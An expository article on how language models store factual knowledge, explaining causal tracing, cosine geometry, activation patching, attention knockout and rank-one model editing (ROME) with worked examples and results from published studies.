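# Causal tracing and cosine geometry as accounts of where and how language models store facts

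## Facts, hidden states and the two questions

Causal tracing and cosine geometry are two methods for studying how a large language model recalls and stores facts. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour through its internal workings. A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. If the text is "The Space Needle is in the city of", a capable model will give "Seattle" the highest probability. The text doesn't mention Seattle, so the model must have learned the fact in training and stored it in some form. Researchers use causal tracing to find the steps in the computation that this particular answer depends on. They use cosine geometry to measure which facts, among many, have internal vectors that point in similar directions.

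Researchers have used causal tracing and cosine geometry to support claims about how language models store facts. Whether either method can support such a claim depends on what "stored" means, which depends on some details of how these models work.

### What counts as a fact

Researchers in this area usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the notation $(s, r, o)$, so the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle becomes (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). *Factual Association* (Kowshik and Feucht, 2024), a short introduction to the field, gives the examples (Miles Davis, plays instrument, trumpet) and (Cat Stevens, plays instrument, guitar). Both triples contain the relation "plays instrument". A relation that many facts share, such as "plays instrument", "capital of", "born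 in" or "speaks", is a relation type.

Models take text as input, so the experimenter has to write a triple's subject and relation as a prompt and leave the model to supply the object. There is always more than one way to word the prompt. "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, calls for the same object as the longer prompt above. A prompt can also have more than one good answer. Kowshik and Feucht expect a decent model to continue "Coltrane plays the" with either "tenor" or "saxophone", and an experiment that tracks only the probability of "saxophone" would count "tenor" as a miss. The triple is therefore a simplification that works best for relations with one short, unambiguous object, which is probably part of why cities and instruments are such common examples.

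### One prompt, layer by layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building language models. The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it.

A token is the unit of text that the model processes. If we assume for simplicity that every word is one token, the prompt has eight: The, Space, Needle, is, in, the, city, of. (Real models often split rarer words into pieces. If "Needle" were split, its last piece would have the role that "Needle" has below.) The two positions that matter throughout are position 3, "Needle", which is the last subject token, and position 8, "of", which is the final prompt token, after which the model has to produce the answer.

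The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, its embedding, and adding a vector that marks the token's position:

$$h_i^{(0)} = \text{emb}(x_i) + \text{pos}(i)$$

A stack of $L$ layers then updates these vectors. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, layer $l$ does this to token $i$:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The layer adds $a_i^{(l)}$ from attention and $m_i^{(l)}$ from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network inside each transformer layer).

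Attention is the only part of a layer through which one token can affect another. A layer has several attention heads working side by side. At the token "of", each head scores every position from "The" to "of", turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds together a transformed copy of each position's vector in proportion to its weight. The MLP layer, by contrast, handles each token's vector separately:

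$$z = \gamma\!\left(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\right), \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,z)$$

The MLP layer rescales the vector ($\gamma$), multiplies the result $z$ by the matrix $W_{fc}$, applies a simple nonlinear function ($\sigma$), and multiplies by the matrix $W_{proj}$. Each layer has its own pair of matrices, which it applies at every position. Some models run attention and the MLP layer in parallel instead of one after the other, which makes little difference to what follows. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes attention heads as moving information between positions and the MLP layer as then computing on it.

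Since every layer only adds to what is already there, the final state of a token is one long sum:

$$h_i^{(L)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}\right)$$

This running sum is usually called the residual stream, a term that *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) applies to the series of hidden states a token passes through. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) infers from the additive form that the stream preserves information and refines it with depth. That seems a little too strong, because a later layer can add a vector that cancels one added earlier. The additive form does guarantee that the state after layer 20 is the embedding plus the contributions of twenty layers, but nothing in the vector marks which layer contributed which part.

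To get an answer, the model takes the last hidden state of the final prompt token, rescales it (LN, for layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\!\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_8^{(L)})\right)$$

So what the model has computed about the Space Needle can affect the prediction only if it is in the vector at "of" by the final layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the state at this token as the only one from which the model can produce the next token.

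Meng and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Each of its hidden states is a list of 1,600 numbers, and an eight-token prompt produces a grid of 8 × 48 = 384 hidden states, not counting the embeddings.

### What the masking rule implies

A token's hidden state can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the equations, the attention term $a_i^{(l)}$ depends on the previous layer's state $h_j^{(l-1)}$ only where $j \le i$. Several consequences follow from this restriction alone, without any experiment.

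The hidden states at "Needle" are the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "was designed by", because the model has no access to the relation at that position. Any information they contain about Seattle was therefore added before the relation appeared. An experimenter can change this by putting the relation first, as in "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", but most prompts in this literature put the subject early.

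The rule also limits how the subject can influence the answer. "Needle" is at position 3 and the model predicts at position 8, so some attention head has to carry the information across, either directly or through a token in between. The final state at "Needle", $h_3^{(L)}$, cannot influence the answer, because no later layer can read it through attention.

### Weights and hidden states

The description so far involves two kinds of numbers, weights and hidden states. The weights are the entries of the embedding table, the attention matrices, $W_{fc}$, $W_{proj}$ and $W_U$. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The model computes the hidden states as it processes each prompt, so they differ from prompt to prompt. An experimenter can read or replace hidden states without changing the weights. *Causal Tongue-Tie*, for instance, reports experiments on hidden states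 in which every weight keeps its released value.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to an older distinction in the philosophy of mind. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, in contrast to an occurrent state, such as actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations (the values computed during a run, including hidden states) would encode occurrent ones. He allows for doubt about whether language models believe anything, and the distinction between weights and activations does not depend on whether they do.

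A fact can be in a model's hidden states but not its weights, or the reverse. For example, given the prompt "The Orrin Tower is in Lisbon. The Orrin Tower is in the city of", a capable model will presumably answer "Lisbon", and its hidden states will carry that city to the final prompt token. Its weights hold no such fact, because the building is invented. Conversely, when a model whose weights store a fact about the Space Needle processes a soup recipe, the fact is still in its weights, but there is no reason to expect any trace of it in the hidden states.

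This matters because causal tracing and cosine geometry both work on hidden states, while "stored" refers to weights. With the original Space Needle prompt, we can infer that the weights supplied "Seattle", since the text did not, but we need more evidence to say which weights did so and in what form. The content of an important hidden state could come from any layer up to that point, or from an earlier token through attention. To address this gap, Meng and colleagues trace hidden states to see what recall depends on, then separately test a hypothesis about storage by changing selected weights so that the model gives a new answer for one fact. This kind of intervention is called model editing.

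### The two questions

Experimenters use causal tracing to find which hidden states carry the recall of a particular fact. For the Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL, they look for which of the 384 states matter to the probability of "Seattle". They corrupt the subject's embeddings, restore a single hidden state from an uncorrupted run, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The result is a position in the grid of states, given by a token and a layer. Each trace concerns one fact, though experimenters can average over many facts afterwards.

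Cosine geometry asks how the vectors of many facts lie relative to each other. Its basic measure is cosine similarity, which for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results), and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vectors' lengths don't affect the value, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1 even though the second is twice as long. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96.

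To apply this to facts, a researcher picks one vector to stand for each fact, often a hidden state at a chosen token and layer, and computes the cosine for every pair. The researcher then checks whether pairs of facts with the same relation have higher cosines than pairs with different relations. For example, the vector for (Miles Davis, plays instrument, trumpet) may have a higher cosine with the one for (Cat Stevens, plays instrument, guitar) than with the one for (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). If this pattern holds on average over many facts, the vectors show relation clustering. The result can depend on which vector stands for a fact and what counts as a high cosine.

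The two questions are different, and an answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. Causal tracing tests whether the output depends on something inside the model by changing it and measuring the effect. A cosine measures how similar two vectors are in direction, and its value is the same whether or not the model uses the direction they share. A trace could show that the state at "Needle" in some layer is decisive for "Seattle" without showing whether that state resembles the corresponding state for the Eiffel Tower.

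### Three senses of "localised"

Claims about where facts are stored tend to use the word "localised", which means different things to different people. A survey preprint of August 2026 on the localisation of knowledge attributes part of the disagreement in the field to definitions, and separates three senses. It appeared on Preprints.org, which does not peer-review its content, according to the platform's page *How it works*. The lack of peer review matters less for definitions than for experimental results, since readers can judge for themselves whether the definitions are useful.

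In the representational sense, a fact is localised if one can recover it from a small number of units in the model. A unit might be a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the space of hidden states. Typical evidence would be a simple classifier that uses only the chosen units and identifies the correct object on prompts outside its training data. This does not show that the information is missing elsewhere. For that stronger claim, the classifier has to perform better with the chosen units than with other sets of the same size.

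A fact is localised in the causal sense if intervening on a small number of units changes the model's behaviour on that fact while the model otherwise keeps working. Anyone who claims this should specify the intervention and whether it shows that the units are necessary for the answer, sufficient for it, or both.

In the editable sense, a fact is localised if changing a small part of the weights is enough to change the fact. The edit must change the model's answer, carry over to other wordings of the same fact, and leave unrelated facts unchanged. Success shows that this part of the weights can alter the model's behaviour, but not that the fact was there to begin with or that editing another part would not have worked as well.

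In all three senses, "small" has to be stated as a number with a unit, which the survey calls the budget of a claim. The same information can look scattered when one counts neurons but compact when one counts directions, so it makes little sense to call a fact localised without specifying the unit.

Causal tracing bears on the causal sense, mainly on sufficiency, because it tests whether restoring one state is enough to bring back the answer while the subject's embeddings remain corrupted. Cosine geometry comes closest to the representational sense, but the fit is loose. High cosines among "plays instrument" facts would suggest that the relation type affects the vectors, but would not show whether "trumpet" could be read off them, or how few units that would take. Neither method changes any weights, so neither tests the editable sense. According to the survey, the definitions do not settle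 whether a fact localised in one sense is also localised in the others, so this has to be tested by experiment.

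## How causal tracing locates the recall of a fact

Causal tracing intervenes on the 384 hidden states in the Space Needle example to find which ones matter to the answer "Seattle". Reading the states isn't enough, because a state may contain information that the model never uses. Meng and colleagues took the idea for causal tracing from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

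### The three runs

In the clean run, the experimenter gives the model the unaltered prompt, records the probability of the correct object $o$, and saves every hidden state.

For the corrupted run, the experimenter uses the same prompt but adds random noise to the embedding of each subject token before the first layer:

$$h_i^{(0)} := h_i^{(0)} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \nu), \qquad \nu = 3\sigma_t$$

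Here $\nu$ sets the size of the noise, and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a body of text. Noise three times that size obscures most of what distinguishes one token from another. In the example, only "Space" and "Needle" receive noise. The model still receives "is in the city of" intact, so it may well name a city, but it has little information about which one. The damage can vary between draws of noise, so the procedure uses ten draws for each prompt.

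The third run, corrupted with restoration, starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one token and layer with the one from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point without further intervention, using one clean state and many corrupted ones.

Let $\mathbb{P}[o]$ be the probability of the right object in the clean run, $\mathbb{P}_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ its probability when the state of token $i$ after layer $l$ is clean again. The total effect (TE) and the indirect effect (IE) are:

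$$\text{TE} = \mathbb{P}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

$$\text{IE}\big(h_i^{(l)}\big) = \mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean}\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - \mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

The total effect is the probability that the noise takes away, and the indirect effect is how much of it one state gives back. Averaging over $N$ facts gives the average total effect (ATE) and, for each state, the average indirect effect:

$$\text{AIE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{IE}_n$$

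Prompts differ in length, so the averages group tokens by role (last subject token, final prompt token and so on) rather than by numerical position in the prompt.

### A worked trace

Suppose that, for the Space Needle prompt, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.40 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. The total effect is then 0.30.

| State restored | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
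|---|---|---|
| "The", layer 15 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "Needle", layer 15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| "Needle", final layer | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| "city", layer 15 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| "of", layer 15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| "of", final layer | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Three of these rows would be the same in any model of this kind. "The" comes before the subject, so the noise doesn't affect its state, and restoring that state changes nothing. Restoring the final state at "Needle" also has no effect, because no later layer can use it. The final state at "of" completely determines the prediction, so restoring it must recover the full 0.30.

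The informative row is "Needle" at layer 15, where restoring one clean vector recovers half of the lost probability in a run with an otherwise scrambled subject. If attention had already copied everything useful from "Needle" to later tokens by layer 10, restoring "Needle" at layer 15 would have been too late to help.

Indirect effects don't add up to the total effect. Restoring "Needle" might give 0.14 at layer 14 and 0.15 at layer 15, but these are mostly the same recovery, because the model computes the state at layer 15 from the one at layer 14. Dividing an indirect effect by the total effect, which gives 50% here, helps to compare models that differ in confidence or in how much the noise affects them.

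### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The right object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

States with large effects appeared in two regions of the grid. The late site, in the last layers at the final prompt token, is unsurprising for the reason just given. The early site is in the middle layers at the last subject token. Its effect peaked at layer 15 (counting from 0), where restoring one hidden state gained 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. However, an appendix gives a probability of 15.0% after restoration there, which would be a gain of only about 6.5 points. Either gain would be large for one vector out of several hundred.

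A hidden state is a running sum, so finding that it matters isn't enough to tell which part of the model supplied the important content. The experimenters therefore restored the outputs of MLP layers ($m_i^{(l)}$) or of attention ($a_i^{(l)}$) instead of whole hidden states. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring ten MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for ten attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the final prompt token, where restoring the attention outputs of ten layers around layer 32 raised the probability from 8.47% to 16.5%.

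These results are averages, and some individual traces look different. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on "Madame". In one trace with a low-confidence answer, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the answer, "piano", seemed to come from the word "performing".

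### Severing the MLP layers

Restoring MLP outputs can help recover the answer. Meng and colleagues also tested whether the early site's effect depends on these outputs. They again restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs of later layers at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The clean state could still travel up the residual stream and reach other tokens through attention, but it could no longer change the outputs of the MLP layers above it.

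With the MLP layers severed, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention instead produced no such change. A natural reading is that a clean state in a low layer identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain what the model needs, and the middle MLP layers add it. On this reading, states in higher layers already contain that information, so they no longer depend on those MLP layers.

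From this the team proposed the localised factual association hypothesis, in which each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that identifies a subject and adds stored properties of that subject, and attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the final token. They also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any given fact equally well. Both claims are about storage in weights, so they go beyond what the traces show.

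### How the subject and relation come together

Causal tracing shows that something important is at "Needle" in the middle layers and at "of" near the end, but it doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this by cutting connections between tokens. Attention is the only route between tokens, so their method, attention knockout, sets chosen attention scores to $-\infty$, which makes the corresponding weights zero after the softmax, and measures the drop in the answer's probability. Information that can't cross in one layer may cross in the next, so they blocked attention in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model answered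 correctly.

Blocking the final prompt token from attending to the subject cut the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words, which express the relation, cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final token before information about the subject. The order was the same when the experimenters used prompts that place the relation before the subject.

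From this and further experiments, Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps.

The hidden state of the last subject token can be read by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, as if it were a final state, and looking at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". The attributes rate is the share of these 50 tokens, leaving out common words, that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. It rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the rate at other positions. Cancelling the updates from ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced it by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. Such broad enrichment of the subject's state is plausible because the masking rule prevents a relation that comes later from affecting the state at "Man".

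In relation propagation, information about the relation moves to the final prompt token. Other tests suggested that the relation words need little processing before this happens, since replacing their states with ones from early layers did less harm than doing the same to the subject.

In the next step, attribute extraction, attention at the final prompt token picks out the attribute that the relation specifies. The experimenters converted each attention update at this token into scores over the vocabulary. For 68.2% of prompts, the top-scoring token in at least one layer was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP updates. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the 68.2% to 30.2%. The answer's average rank in the subject's state was about 1,000th, so this step does more than copy the top item from that state.

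Enrichment would explain why MLP layers matter at the early site, and extraction would explain why attention matters at the late site. But Geva and colleagues concluded that attention weights store some facts too, because in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head themselves linked the subject's tokens to the answer. Much of this evidence depends on reading intermediate vectors with the output matrix, which the model applies only at the end. The researchers acknowledge that this is an approximation, especially in early layers.

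### Right answers without recall

The model answered all of these prompts correctly, but a model can give the right answer without having learned the fact. Someone who has never heard of Astrid Lindgren might guess from her name that she was born in Sweden. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly in CounterFact, the dataset behind most of this work. They judged that 510 probably allow this kind of shortcut and that 365 concern subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised.

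Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text, and traced 1,000 of each. The heuristic prompts used made-up people, so the model couldn't have learned anything about them. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the last subject token. For heuristics, no position stood out, and for guesswork and ordinary text, the late layers at the final prompt token mattered most. They then traced a mixture with about a third each of recall, heuristics and guesswork. The result roughly matched the original one, although two thirds of the prompts didn't support it individually.

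Attention knockout also gave different results for different kinds of answer. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the answer's probability by up to 80% for exact recall and by about 40% for guesswork.

On balance, this supports the hypothesis that the early site is related to memory, since the peak is clearest where recall is most likely and absent from ordinary text. But an average trace can hide a lot of variety. The sorting is also imperfect, because the researchers use Wikipedia page views as a proxy for what the model has memorised, and they report that some questionable prompts got past their filters.

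### Corrupting the relation

The traces so far all come from adding noise to the subject, so they show where the model handles information about the subject. The algorithm also allows noise on other words. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL by adding noise to the relation words and leaving the subject intact.

This map looked quite different. When the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs and averaged the effects over all layers, the last relation token, which is also the final prompt token, gained 2.23 points, and no other position gained more than 0.06. The contrast was similar in GPT-J (3.15 points against at most 0.06), but in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the last relation token gained only 0.06.

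Part of this follows from the masking rule. When the subject comes first, noise on later words can't reach it, so restoring the subject's states has no effect. The low figures for the subject are therefore weak evidence that it isn't involved in processing the relation. The low figures for the earlier relation words are more informative, because the noise did reach those words. These figures suggest that the model processes the relation mostly at the last word, and that MLP layers from the bottom of the stack to the middle-late layers are involved.

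Liu and colleagues then examined what the state at this token contains. For each relation, they collected 200 possible objects from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and counted how many appeared among the state's 50 highest-scoring tokens. The share rose until about layer 36 of 48. They conclude that the model gathers candidates that suit the relation and extracts the answer from among them. Part of their evidence for the extraction step is a correlation of 0.97 across layers between this share and the rank of the right object. The correlation adds little, because two quantities that both rise with depth will correlate strongly whether or not one depends on the other. This account can fit with that of Geva and colleagues, since the final token could hold candidates that suit the relation and the model could use attention to find the one that also suits the subject.

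Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), introduced by Meng and colleagues, edits a fact by changing an MLP matrix so that it gives a new output at the last subject token. When a prompt starts with the subject, the model hasn't yet reached the relation at that token, so the new output can influence whatever relation follows. Liu and colleagues tested for this by editing one fact about a subject and then asking about a different relation. After ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL named his club as Shanghai Shenhua. Across 10,000 edits, the correct object for the second relation stayed more probable than the newly inserted one only 41.1% of the time.

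Their own method, RETS, edits at the last relation token in layer 36 and scored 78.5% on the same test. But the new answer carried over to paraphrases only 71.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% for ROME, and the edits disrupted answers about other subjects with the same relation more than ROME's did. This is what one would expect if the model uses a vector at the subject for many relations and a vector at the end of the relation for many subjects. The next section takes up the separate question of whether a trace can predict the best place to edit.

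### Other models

Meng and colleagues repeated their traces on other models, from GPT-2 Medium (334 million parameters) to GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They found the early site in every model, though at different layers. Attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL.

That difference is much larger in some newer models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B had high effects in the early MLP layers. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the highest effects at the last subject token came from attention in the earliest layers.

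They also severed the layers in which the effects were most concentrated, and this pointed the other way:

| Model | Drop in AIE, MLP severed | Drop in AIE, attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

Severing early attention in Qwen does less damage than we would expect if early attention is so important there. Choe and colleagues suggest that severing fails to suppress attention because information can take another route around the blocked layer. To check this, they set attention outputs to zero over five consecutive layers, which sharply reduced the number of subject-related tokens the Qwen-based models produced when done in the early layers.

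The researchers conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention. That is possible, but the severing results show that the MLP layers remain essential in Qwen, and early attention could matter because it gathers information that those layers then use. For example, attention might assemble names that span several tokens, but the Qwen pattern stayed the same when the researchers tested 100 facts about single-token subjects. They found no architectural explanation either. None of the features they examined separated the two groups, including the size of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, and the vocabulary size. There were also exceptions within model families. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, for example, zeroing early attention did the most damage.

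Masked diffusion models test the early site more stringently. Such a model starts from a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps. The masking rule doesn't apply, so every token can attend to every other token, including later ones. The state at "Needle" can therefore depend on "is in the city of", and the model can combine subject and relation at any position. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with conventional models of similar size, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They appended blanks to the prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first blank.

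All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. LLaDA is stronger evidence for this pattern than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights, so Dream may have inherited the pattern. The peaks in the diffusion models were lower and more spread out, even when Park and Jo used normalised effects and compared only facts on which both models were about equally confident. In their traces, Qwen2.5-7B showed some early attention effect, but it was secondary to the MLP site. The two studies agree that Qwen has an additional early attention effect but disagree about how much it matters. None of the models in these studies is larger than GPT-NeoX, so how far the pattern extends to much larger models is unknown.

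### How the experimenter's choices change the map

A trace also depends on three choices the experimenter makes: how to corrupt the subject, how to score the answer, and how many layers to restore at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied all three in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another run, and causal tracing is the form that uses noise to corrupt the subject.

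#### Noise or a swapped subject

An experimenter can corrupt the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" by swapping the subject, giving "The Colosseum is in", instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 such pairs and restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time. Noise produced the familiar peak around layer 16, but the peak nearly disappeared with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

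One explanation is that noise puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training, so parts of the model stop working normally. The evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Under noise, they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Swapping a name left the heads working as usual, but with the names exchanged. Restoring the states that normally steer these heads repaired the model's behaviour after a swap, but only partly after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping gave sharper peaks than noise did.

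The restored state also has to supply different information under the two corruptions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but will miss any that recognise a political leader or prepare to name a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. Noise removes that shared information too. The peak's extra height under noise could therefore come partly from real recall of general properties, such as the Eiffel Tower being a landmark, and partly from repair of damage that the noise caused, but the peak alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

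The amount of noise also matters. When Meng and colleagues reduced it from three standard deviations to one, the total effect was so small that they could hardly measure indirect effects. Their maps showed much the same pattern after other changes, such as using noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings, or also adding noise to the token after the subject.

#### Probability or logit difference

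Meng and colleagues score a restoration by the probability it returns. An alternative uses the logits, the scores that the model computes before the softmax. With "Rome" as the answer to the swapped prompt, the logit difference is

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \text{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

The patching effect is the rise in this difference, usually as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

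The same change in a logit can change the probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. If a restoration adds 1 to the logit of the right answer and leaves the others alone, a probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.03, but a probability of 0.30 rises to about 0.54. The second increase is about fourteen times larger. A map of probabilities will therefore tend to exaggerate the effects of states that already come close to restoring the answer and understate the effects of the rest.

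Zhang and Nanda found roughly this. They summed the effects at the last subject token over all layers and divided by the sum for the middle subject tokens. With swapped subjects, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 and 0.77, so in logit difference the last subject token had less total effect than the middle ones. The claim that recall happens specifically at the last subject token is therefore much weaker when effects are measured in logit difference.

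Probability also can't fall below zero. If the right answer has a probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, restoring a component can lower it by at most 0.03, so a component that lowers the right answer's probability is hard to detect. For these reasons, Zhang and Nanda recommend using logit difference, and swapping subjects wherever suitable pairs exist.

#### One layer or a window

The comparison of MLP layers with attention in GPT-2 XL relied on restoring ten layers together. Using the original settings, noise and probability, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums of their layers' separate effects. Restoring single MLP layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15.

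There are two likely reasons why restoring a window of layers has a larger effect than restoring a single layer. After an experimenter restores one layer, the next layer adds a corrupted output again, whereas a window keeps the corruption out for several layers in a row. The layers may also do something together that none of them does alone, in which case the larger effect is real but belongs to the group. Either way, the result applies to the whole window. When Meng and colleagues plot an MLP effect at layer 17, they have restored layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model's depth. The peak of 8.7 points at layer 15 doesn't have this problem because it came from restoring one hidden state, but that state contains the summed output of every layer below it.

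## What a causal trace shows about storage

Meng and colleagues traced hidden states, but the hypothesis they drew from the traces is about weights. To get from "restoring this state recovers the answer" to "the weights here store the fact", one has to accept four claims:

- The restored state carries information that the model can use to produce the answer.
- MLP layers at or below that point added the information. It did not come from the subject's embeddings or arrive through attention.
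- The weights of those MLP layers hold the fact itself. They do not merely transform something that other weights supplied.
- The model depends on those weights whenever it recalls the fact, whatever the prompt.

A trace tests directly whether the state carries usable information. Restoring MLP outputs and severing MLP layers help show where that information came from. But all of these experiments change a layer's output, which depends on the layer's input as well as its weights. Suppose an early layer adds a vector meaning roughly "Seattle landmark", and layer 15 turns this into a form that attention can copy. Restoring layer 15's output would bring back "Seattle", even though the link between the Space Needle and Seattle is in the earlier layer's weights.

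### Rank-one editing

Meng and colleagues tested whether the weights of a middle MLP layer can hold a fact by editing those weights. Their method, ROME, treats the matrix $W_{proj}$ in one MLP layer as a linear associative memory, which is a matrix that maps each key vector to its own value vector. The key identifies the subject and is the vector that $W_{proj}$ receives at the last subject token. The value is the vector that the MLP layer outputs there. If the columns of $K$ are the keys and the columns of $V$ are their values, a matrix $W$ stores the pairs well when $WK \approx V$.

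An edit adds a new pair $(k_*, v_*)$ while disturbing the old pairs as little as possible. ROME therefore looks for the matrix $\hat{W}$ that minimises $\lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The solution is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $C = KK^T$, which the experimenters estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T k$, which is small if $k$ has little overlap with $k_*$. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ is (1, 0), for example, a key of (0, 1) gives the same output as before, and a key of (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. The update is a single column vector times a single row vector, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

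To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes $k_*$ by averaging the key at "Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with the subject. It then finds $v_*$ by gradient descent. With the weights fixed, it adjusts the MLP layer's output at "Needle" until the model predicts "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". Finally, it inserts the pair with the formula above.

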